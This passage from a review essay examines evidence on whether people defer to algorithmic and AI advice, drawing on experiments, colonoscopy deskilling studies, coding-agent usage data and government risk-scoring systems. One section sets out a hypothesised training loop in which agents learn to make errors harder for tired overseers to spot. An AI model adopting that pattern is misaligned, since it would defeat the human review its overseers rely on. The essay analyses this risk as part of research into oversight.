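The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, while comparable members of the public barely reacted. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration. It would be if the description were true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. People who take their organisation's assurances seriously will use a well-tested system better but will also be easier to mislead about a bad one.

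The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The comparison also can't show which part of a cadet's education made the difference, or whether the academy simply attracts people who are less easily swayed.

### Civil servants who did not defer to the algorithm

The strongest evidence against automatic deference in government comes from three Dutch experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023). Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. They did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 participants, the second, with 904, or the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

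In the second experiment, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, although people sometimes cite the research as showing that officials follow algorithms selectively. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert to it.

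These results rule out a large preference for algorithms over experts in this kind of task, but people could still defer to both equally. For example, a clerk who would sign an expert's memo unread may well sign the software's recommendation unread too.

Selective adherence would also be hard to detect from an office's override rate. If a clerk expects one group of claimants to cheat, a wrongful refusal in that group won't seem surprising. A clerk who checks payslips only when a recommendation seems surprising therefore won't check the ones that would reveal the error.

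### What people have to answer for

An obvious way to make people more careful is to hold them accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested this remedy on two groups of participants. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students were accountable for in a simulated flight task. Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for response time or for tracking a target.

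A clerk with a target of forty files an hour is accountable for speed all day, so it would be wrong to conclude that clerks defer because nobody holds them to account. Adding accuracy to the target could change the clerk's behaviour without making the office stricter overall.

Reminding people of their legal responsibility may have less effect. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, nearly all students, acted as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that misjudged three of the ten. Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking the information was essential. Another read that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to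 answer questions about their reasoning.

For the first job, people with the error warning opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, against 8.3 for those with basic instructions only. Those with the responsibility notice opened 10.5. They said they felt more responsible, but their extra checking was not statistically significant. However, the study was too small to rule out an effect as large as the warning's. The 95% confidence interval for the notice's effect runs from about four fewer pages to eight more.

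One explanation under the checking rule is that the warning makes people think an error is more likely, while the notice only makes the personal consequences of missing one worse. Those consequences matter little to someone who believes the dashboard is almost always right.

Neither message clearly improved the choices. On average, each group picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants for each job, which left little room for improvement. Yet people who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than people who had received only the basic instructions did. For the second job, the only statistically clear increase in their checking was in transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the researchers had planted the errors elsewhere. Using clicks to measure careful review would have made this group look better, although its decisions were not clearly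 better.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Some legal scholars expected liability to discourage doctors from using AI. Courts tend to favour standard treatment, so a doctor who harmed a patient by following an unusual recommendation would seem vulnerable in a lawsuit. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 US adults standing in for jurors.

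Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

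Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. In Germany, experts appointed by the court have great influence over malpractice cases, so the researchers recruited doctors as well as members of the public. The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received. (The German doctors' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

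| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Both papers emphasise the difference between accepting and rejecting the same advice. But a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so this comparison mixes the benefit of agreeing with the AI with the benefit of giving standard treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two. In 2020, agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving standard treatment added 0.68 points. Jurors therefore cared more about whether the doctor had agreed with the AI than about whether the treatment was standard.

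By 2023, agreement added only 0.42 points among US adults, about a third as much as before, though the effect was still statistically significant for both doses. The German results were less consistent, with doctors clearly favouring agreement only when the patient had received the high dose, and the public only when the patient had received the standard dose.

Hindsight may account for part of the effect. In the versions where the doctor rejects the advice, readers learn that the doctor's choice harmed the patient and that the AI had recommended something else. They may blame the doctor for passing up what looks like the better option, and might react the same way if the rejected advice had come from a colleague. No version included a human adviser, so these experiments can't separate hindsight from a reaction specific to AI advice.

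Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied a more common mistake, in which a radiologist overlooks something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people took part. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 50.0% did when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

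This could push radiologists towards agreeing with the AI. Suppose a radiologist examines 100 AI alerts that all look like false alarms, but two are real bleeds. Dismissing all 100 spares 98 patients an unnecessary follow-up, but exposes the radiologist to two possible lawsuits in which most jurors would side with the patient. Confirming all 100 wastes the time of 98 patients, few of whom would sue. Even a radiologist who judges alerts better than the AI may therefore find it safer to agree with it.

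Information about the AI's mistakes can weaken this pressure. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. According to AZmed, when participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Hospitals may therefore protect staff who disagree with an AI system by measuring and publishing its error rate.

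In March 2026, the same team published another experiment with mock jurors. Penn State reports that how AI fits into a clinician's workflow influenced judgments of the doctor's liability. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, co-author Brian Sheppard suggests that hospitals could use such findings to decide whether to direct doctors to follow a particular workflow. A doctor's legal risk would then depend partly on a procedure the employer chose.

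These experiments all measure how people judge doctors, not how doctors decide whether to follow advice. Tacconelli and colleagues expect liability to influence doctors mostly indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. This is plausible, but it involves several steps, and their experiment tests only how jurors or experts react. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may still face less legal risk by rejecting its advice.

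### Higher stakes without better judgement

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, predicted that people who stood to lose money would reject more bad advice and accept more good advice. They asked 302 participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's answer. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, and for one set of reviews each wrong answer cost 80 cents.

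The penalty did not help people resist wrong advice. It made people who saw only the AI's verdict 6% less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong, and those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT 8% less likely. These changes are the opposite of what was predicted, but they are uncertain because the type of pressure did not significantly predict either of the study's two measures of reliance.

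The difficulty of the task may explain the result. People can usually tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 55% of the time, so extra care could have helped very little. At that accuracy, participants under the penalty would lose between eight and nine cents per answer on average. Skipping the reviews would have been sensible, but participants had to answer every one.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, in which people could decline to answer. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose details that their AI system would almost always get wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing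 for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | How advice arrived | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
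| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with access to the AI answered nearly every question and were usually wrong. In the second experiment, without money at stake, access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Putting money at stake improved results slightly. In the third experiment, people with access to AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when they could lose money, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they still chose to answer 92% of the questions. With equal gains and losses, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above one half, and theirs was about one in six.

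Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that this cannot be sensible delegation, on the grounds that the advice was usually wrong. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI, and someone who had found such systems reliable on other subjects had some reason to believe its answers. When the researchers tried three more advanced models, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The extreme error rate therefore results from the experiment's design and does not show how often AI systems are wrong in general.

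The drop in declined answers still matters, because declining is often the safest decision in an office. For the benefits clerk, declining to answer means asking the claimant for more documents. A missing payslip should prompt that request, but if the screen already shows "refuse" with a fluent explanation, the clerk may never consider whether there is enough evidence for any decision.

Rewards for accuracy will probably work best where people have a useful way to be more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could consult the AI less often or decline to answer, and some did. Haduong and Smith's participants could only think harder about a question they had little ability to answer.

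### The missing employer

Nobody in these experiments could lose a job or a promotion by disagreeing with a machine. Haduong and Smith's participants risked 80 cents at a time. Kupfer and colleagues' students expected questions about their reasoning but never had to justify their choices. The West Point cadets belonged to a real hierarchy, but their small course credit depended only on completing the survey.

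An employer's power also lasts longer than an experimenter's. A clerk who overrides the software has to face the same supervisor the next day, and over several months may notice which colleagues get into trouble and for what. A single instruction at the start of a half-hour experiment can't reproduce that, so weak effects in the laboratory don't show that authority has little effect at work.

Authority is also difficult to measure because people can obey without deferring. A clerk might read the file, conclude that the software is wrong and confirm its recommendation anyway to avoid an argument. The clerk has still judged the case, so this is not deference. Most of these experiments could not have detected such obedience, because participants had no reason to hide their opinion. More time to read files would not help a clerk who already knows that the answer is wrong.

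Kahn and colleagues mention an especially important untested case, in which standing orders tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying it with teams in a laboratory. An experiment in a civilian office could get closer to real conditions. For several months, randomly chosen clerks would need a supervisor's approval each time they wanted to override a recommendation. Researchers would plant some wrong recommendations, correct the results before any letters went out, and ask clerks in confidence what they would have decided themselves. If the clerks who needed approval confirmed more of the planted errors than the other clerks but gave equally accurate answers in private, the approval rule would be producing obedience. If their private answers got worse as well, they would have begun to defer.

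## Studies that follow people over time

Most of the experiments so far lasted an hour or less, but gradual deference is supposed to build over weeks or years. To observe it, researchers have to follow the same people through repeated use of a system. Many studies instead compare new users with experienced ones, which is quicker but can mislead. Suppose half of a benefits office's recruits dislike the software and resign within a year. The clerks who remain will defer more, on average, than the next group of recruits, even if no clerk has changed.

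### Complacency after twenty minutes

The classic study of change through repeated use covers a very short period. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people watch an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently with either system.

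The checking rule suggests an explanation. When a system's error rate is steady, as with benefits software that gets 5% of files wrong month after month, people soon learn what to expect and can turn to their other tasks. They have a reason to keep checking if the error rate keeps changing.

The study follows the same people, so it is evidence of real change, but only within a single sitting. Later work was on a similar scale. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training, then two sessions of three blocks each on a flight simulator. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

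### Trust after a failure

Failures interrupt this process, though people tolerate many of them. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2017), participants began with a reliable system, which then became 90%, 80% or 70% reliable in randomly ordered blocks. Trust declined steadily during the 70% block but not during the other two.

How long a loss of trust lasts depends on how people weigh old experience against new. The clerk in the earlier example kept a full tally, so one discovered error made checking worthwhile for another 29 files. Suppose another clerk gives recent files more weight by moving the estimated error rate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the estimate is 1% after a long run without errors, one error raises it to about 11%. After twelve error-free files, it falls below one in thirty and checking is no longer worthwhile.

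This second clerk's deference would drop each time an error came to light, then rise again. If that happens once in every hundred files, the clerk checks about twelve of them, all just after the error is discovered. A researcher who visited the office twice could find deference rising, falling or unchanged, depending on the days chosen.

Workload may also stop people from updating their trust. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* reports an experiment in which participants had a single task, classifying vessels. Its discussion suggests that busier operators might stop tracking how well the automation performs and rely on their earlier judgement of it. The experiment did not test this. If it is right, an office clerk who formed a good opinion of the software during a quiet period could keep that opinion through a busy one without checking it against the software's recent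 performance.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most cited evidence on change over months comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

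Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They interpret this as a sign of deskilling, in which regular use of a system reduces a person's unaided ability. The table shows the result by centre, with the "after" figures calculated by subtracting each centre's "before" figures from its totals.

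| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, but the patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of people aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. However, the later group also included more men, who have more adenomas. The decline remained after adjustment for sex and for being over or under 60. But the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of cases, so Budzyń and colleagues could not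 fully adjust for it.

The examinations done with AI make the result harder to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months before. An earlier trial found that this device raises detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, and no doctor had lost any ability, an assisted rate of 25.3% implies an unaided rate of about 21% in similar patients, which is close to the observed unaided rate of 22.4%. The later figures are therefore roughly what we would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas. They would also fit a loss of attention that affected the doctors whether the AI was on or off.

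The speed of the decline is odd too. These doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The analysis includes 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor, though they will have done others that were not included. Budzyń and colleagues make a fair argument that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months for unrelated reasons, but the same experience makes it hard to believe that AI destroyed the skill so quickly. If the effect is real, a change in habits of attention seems more likely than forgetting how to recognise an adenoma.

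Critics disagreed about what such a change in attention would mean. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. In another letter in the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more pessimistic, arguing that doctors wait for the AI's markings and stop searching systematically. They cited an experiment that found shorter eye movements when the AI was on. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

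A trial in Norway has since followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations and counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
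| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. In the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, although the two studies' intervals overlap. The less experienced group is harder to judge because its members were still learning, and their ordinary progress over the nearly two years before the last phase could have hidden a loss of skill.

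Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested people after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any deskilling might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest growths, which an inattentive doctor may be most likely to miss.

At a Japanese hospital, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this as reassuring, while noting that it came from one centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. (The editorial also places the Polish decline mainly among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish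 study had none.)

A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the Japanese data, doctors without AI found more large adenomas than doctors with AI, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones, which would be a harmful reallocation of skill. But cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so the difference might also mean that sicker patients were examined without AI.

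The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on skill retention. Together, the three studies provide weak evidence of lasting deskilling and leave open whether there is a temporary lapse in attention. None of them directly measures deference, because on days without AI there is no recommendation to accept. They are relevant to *d* in the checking rule, the chance that a person who checks will find the error.

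### How users of coding agents supervise them

Much larger numbers come from software development. Claude Code is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. By default it asks permission for each action, but users can let it run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them gave this blanket approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next.)

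These curves compare users at different levels of experience and don't follow a fixed group. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Part of the rise may come from users eventually changing a default setting they never liked.

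Anthropic interprets the combination as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A competent manager might supervise a trusted employee the same way. Other company data fit this interpretation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have been right to intervene less.

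Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, also links delegation to knowledge. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject well. Confirmed success was also more common among skilled users, at around 30% of sessions for those of intermediate skill or better, compared with 15% for novices. But one sign of success was the user saying that the work was good, which a user who was deferring to the agent would also say.

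The other reading is that attention lapses. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more. The increase in interruptions may even disappear when measured per action. In Anthropic's second study, each instruction set off about five actions in novices' sessions and twelve in experts'. If new and long-standing users differ in the same way, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns works out to 1.0 and 0.75 interruptions per hundred actions. This is only a rough check, because knowing a subject isn't the same as having used the tool for a long time.

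A refusal at a permission prompt doesn't count as an interruption, either. Users who stop approving individual actions can no longer object that way, so some of their extra interruptions may replace refusals. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive.

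Approving every step does not guarantee scrutiny either. David Gomes and Travis McPeak of Cursor, which sells a rival coding tool, also write that repeated prompts lead to careless approval, though they give no data and were introducing a product meant to reduce the prompts. If they are right, a switch to blanket approval may sometimes only reveal that users were already deferring to the tool when they approved each step.

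Both readings could be true of the same person. An experienced programmer may quickly notice when an agent is stuck but no longer notice a plausible mistake in the middle of its work. To tell how far each reading applies, Anthropic would need to know which actions were wrong and whether users interrupted those actions. A rising interruption rate, like the override rate, is not enough to establish this by itself.

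### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the boldest claim about change over time, which is that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The paper extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to people who must approve an agent's actions while also doing their own work.

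Their position paper reports no new experiment. It mostly documents, from other people's research, how people behave at one point in time. Users mistake fluent prose or the presence of citations for accuracy. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some developers report that reviewing an agent's work is stultifying and leaves them distant from code they are responsible for. These are good reasons to expect poor supervision, but they don't show that people lose ability over time, since a person can take shortcuts from the first day.

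There is less evidence of actual decline. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of deskilling and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model. A person who does less of the writing might well show less brain activity at the time and recover it the next day. The essay writers were also using AI rather than supervising an agent. The paper describes no study that tested the slogan's claim by measuring the same overseers' abilities before and after months of supervising agents.

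Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human feedback, including approvals. If tired overseers approve plans because they read smoothly, training may produce smoother plans, which weaken scrutiny further. This further step in the argument is explicitly an inference.

Suppose an agent can present its plans in two styles. The detailed plans are wrong 10% of the time, and a tired overseer catches 60% of those errors, so 94% of the plans win approval. The smooth plans are wrong 20% of the time, but the overseer catches only 20% of those errors, so 96% win approval. Training on approvals would therefore favour the smooth style, despite its higher error rate. An alert overseer who catches 90% of errors in either style would approve 91% of the detailed plans and 82% of the smooth ones, so training would favour the detailed style. Training rewards a low value of the error rate multiplied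 by *d*, the share of errors caught, and an agent can lower that product either by making fewer errors or by making them harder to see.

The mechanism is coherent, but Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop and do not show it occurring in a deployed system. Developers could also break the loop by comparing approvals with independent checks of the work.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions, so the user must keep track of a whole plan. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point explains why adapting may be harder. The second is a forecast, and the Norwegian and Japanese results are a reason not to assume that exposure always leaves people worse off.

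### Learning to ignore the system

People can also come to rely less on a system over time. Trust declined steadily in Yu and colleagues' 70% block, and the experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Some disliked its sound signal, and false markings can be exhausting. But they may already have been finding most of the larger polyps, so their results do not prove that they ignored the AI.

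Ignoring a system can be as sensible as deferring to it. Suppose the benefits software also issues fraud warnings. Investigating a warning causes the clerk 2 units of trouble, and missing a real fraud causes 100. If fewer than one warning in fifty is real, the clerk does better to dismiss them all. The supplier then improves the software so that one warning in ten is real. A clerk who closes warnings unread will not notice the improvement, just as a clerk who confirms recommendations unread does not notice that they have become worse.

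Neither of the two clerks is judging the cases, although their records look like opposites. One overrides almost none of the AI's recommendations. The other overrides nearly all of them, and a manager might mistake this for independent thinking.

### What a decisive study would have to measure

Some proposals concentrate on unaided skill. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, define a "Human Cognitive Drift Rate" from periodic tests with the AI switched off:

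$$\text{drift rate} = \frac{Q_H(t_2) - Q_H(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Here $Q_H(t)$ is the person's unaided performance at time *t*, and a negative rate means decline. Taken at face value, the Polish figures give a drift of about −2 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a simulation without human participants.

A study of gradual deference would need the drift rate, but that alone would not be enough. A clerk could score perfectly on each test without the software and still confirm its recommendations unread for the rest of the month, while another could lose some skill but still open every file. The study would have to measure ability and use of that ability separately, in the same people, at many points over at least a year.

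For the second part, the office could again use planted errors and logs of opened documents. Researchers would need roughly 350 planted errors at each measurement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40%, if the responses were independent. Giving 90 clerks four each would be enough. A clerk who handles 300 files a week would see about one planted error a week, too few to change the software's apparent reliability by much.

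Researchers would also have to audit the software's error rate each month, because an improvement could justify less checking. They would need to record staffing and targets too, since a clerk may check less in November only because two colleagues left in October.

A comparison group would account for changes like the one in the Polish patients. The office could introduce the software in randomly chosen teams first and in the others several months later, giving all of them similar files. At the end, it could withdraw the software from some teams for a few months. If the clerks' unaided accuracy had dropped, a recovery within weeks would mean they had been paying less attention, while a lasting drop would mean they had lost skill. The office would also need to test departing clerks, because those who still insisted on reading every file might be the first to leave.

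## Records of decisions in welfare, courts, policing and health insurance

Some institutions count how often their staff depart from a system's recommendation, though few plant errors in their own files to test whether staff catch them. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 files, its software is wrong in 10% of them, and the clerks override the software in 0.6%. Even if every override corrected an error, the clerks would have caught only 60 of the 1,000 errors, or 6%.

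The same 60 overrides could come from excellent clerks. If the software were wrong in 0.6% of files, they might have caught every error. If it were wrong in only 0.1%, at least 50 of the 60 overrides would have rejected correct recommendations. When staff override a share *o* of all recommendations and a share *e* of all recommendations are wrong, staff catch at most *o*/*e* of the errors, so *o* is of little use for judging how well they catch errors unless *e* is known.

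### Spanish police and prison scores

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, police assess her case with software called VioGén, which produces a risk score that largely determines her protection. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers check discreetly from time to time on women with the lowest scores and give those with the highest an alarm button. Officers can raise a score if they see more danger, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

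Officials gave much the same figure a decade later in a New York Times investigation, which The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either police behaviour has changed little since 2014 or people are still repeating that year's number.

Eticas (2024), a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, studied VioGén from outside after the responsible ministry did not accept its offer of a free internal audit. An extract in the AI Incident Database reports that officers raise the score in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. This matches the checking rule's prediction, though the auditors warn that the women and lawyers they spoke to were not a representative sample.

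The error rate is harder to establish, because a risk score is a probability. About 8% of women with a "negligible" rating and 14% of those with a "low" one have reported further harm, according to The Star. Not all of those ratings were mistakes, because if each woman in a group has a 10% chance of further violence, about one in ten will suffer it, and no officer can know in advance which one. To find out whether officers should raise more scores, the ministry would have to check whether the women who came to harm had shown warning signs that the questionnaire missed.

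In a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk. Whether this makes the scores useless depends on how many of all the women assessed receive such ratings. If 85% did, to take an invented figure, women with higher ratings would still face more than four times the homicide risk of the others. The scores could then be informative on average and still leave most of the victims with little protection.

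Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Eticas' *RisCanvi* reports that staff seem to accept the tool's evaluation by default "in the majority of cases", which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all of them. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and often more lenient. If so, staff who defer to it may release more people than they would on their own judgement.

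An official study from 2014 found that RisCanvi had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. This means that 77% of the inmates who reoffended had been rated medium or high risk, as had about 43% of those who did not reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* misreads the sensitivity as meaning that 77 of every 100 inmates with those ratings reoffended. Eticas reports that 42.7% of inmates with those ratings did not reoffend, which looks like a similar misreading of the specificity.

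Suppose 20 of 100 released inmates will reoffend. RisCanvi would give a medium or high rating to about 15 of those 20, and to about 34 of the 80 who will not reoffend. Fewer than one in three people with such a rating would therefore reoffend, and an official who took the 77% at face value would defer to the tool too readily.

An override rate leaves out cases where there is no current recommendation to accept or reject. RisCanvi assessments expire after six months, and Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

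### From one office to the next

The people who produce scores also pass them to others with more power. In the Basque Country, police use a 20-item questionnaire to assess domestic violence, and AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that judges receive the result as evidence in every case. A judge who sees less danger than the score suggests then has to disagree with both the police and the algorithm.

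A formula can keep its authority for decades. In 1993, after an escaped prisoner took part in a triple murder, Spain's justice ministry commissioned a table of ten risk factors to guide decisions on temporary release. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found it in more than 200 court rulings from 2024. The table classifies foreign prisoners without local ties as high risk even when they have no other risk factors.

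A judge may cite a score after examining it, or in order to reject it, so a citation does not prove deference. But each office may assume that another has checked the score. Prison staff may forward a doubtful score because they expect a judge to review it, and the judge may accept it because it comes from professionals who know the prisoner.

### Rules that make agreement easier

In 2014 Poland began sorting all unemployed people into three profiles, using a computer-based interview at the job centre. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of people had the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third, and the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system also deprived unemployed people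 of a right of appeal.

Staff had little faith in the profiling system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The government later decided to scrap it. Even if staff rarely overrode such a system, that would be poor evidence that they trusted it. Many of them probably accepted profiles they would have changed if the rules had made it easier, which is obedience rather than deference.

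An override count can also miss disagreement. The interview question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 set answers, and a clerk who wanted a different profile for someone could, in principle, have picked a different answer instead of overriding the profile.

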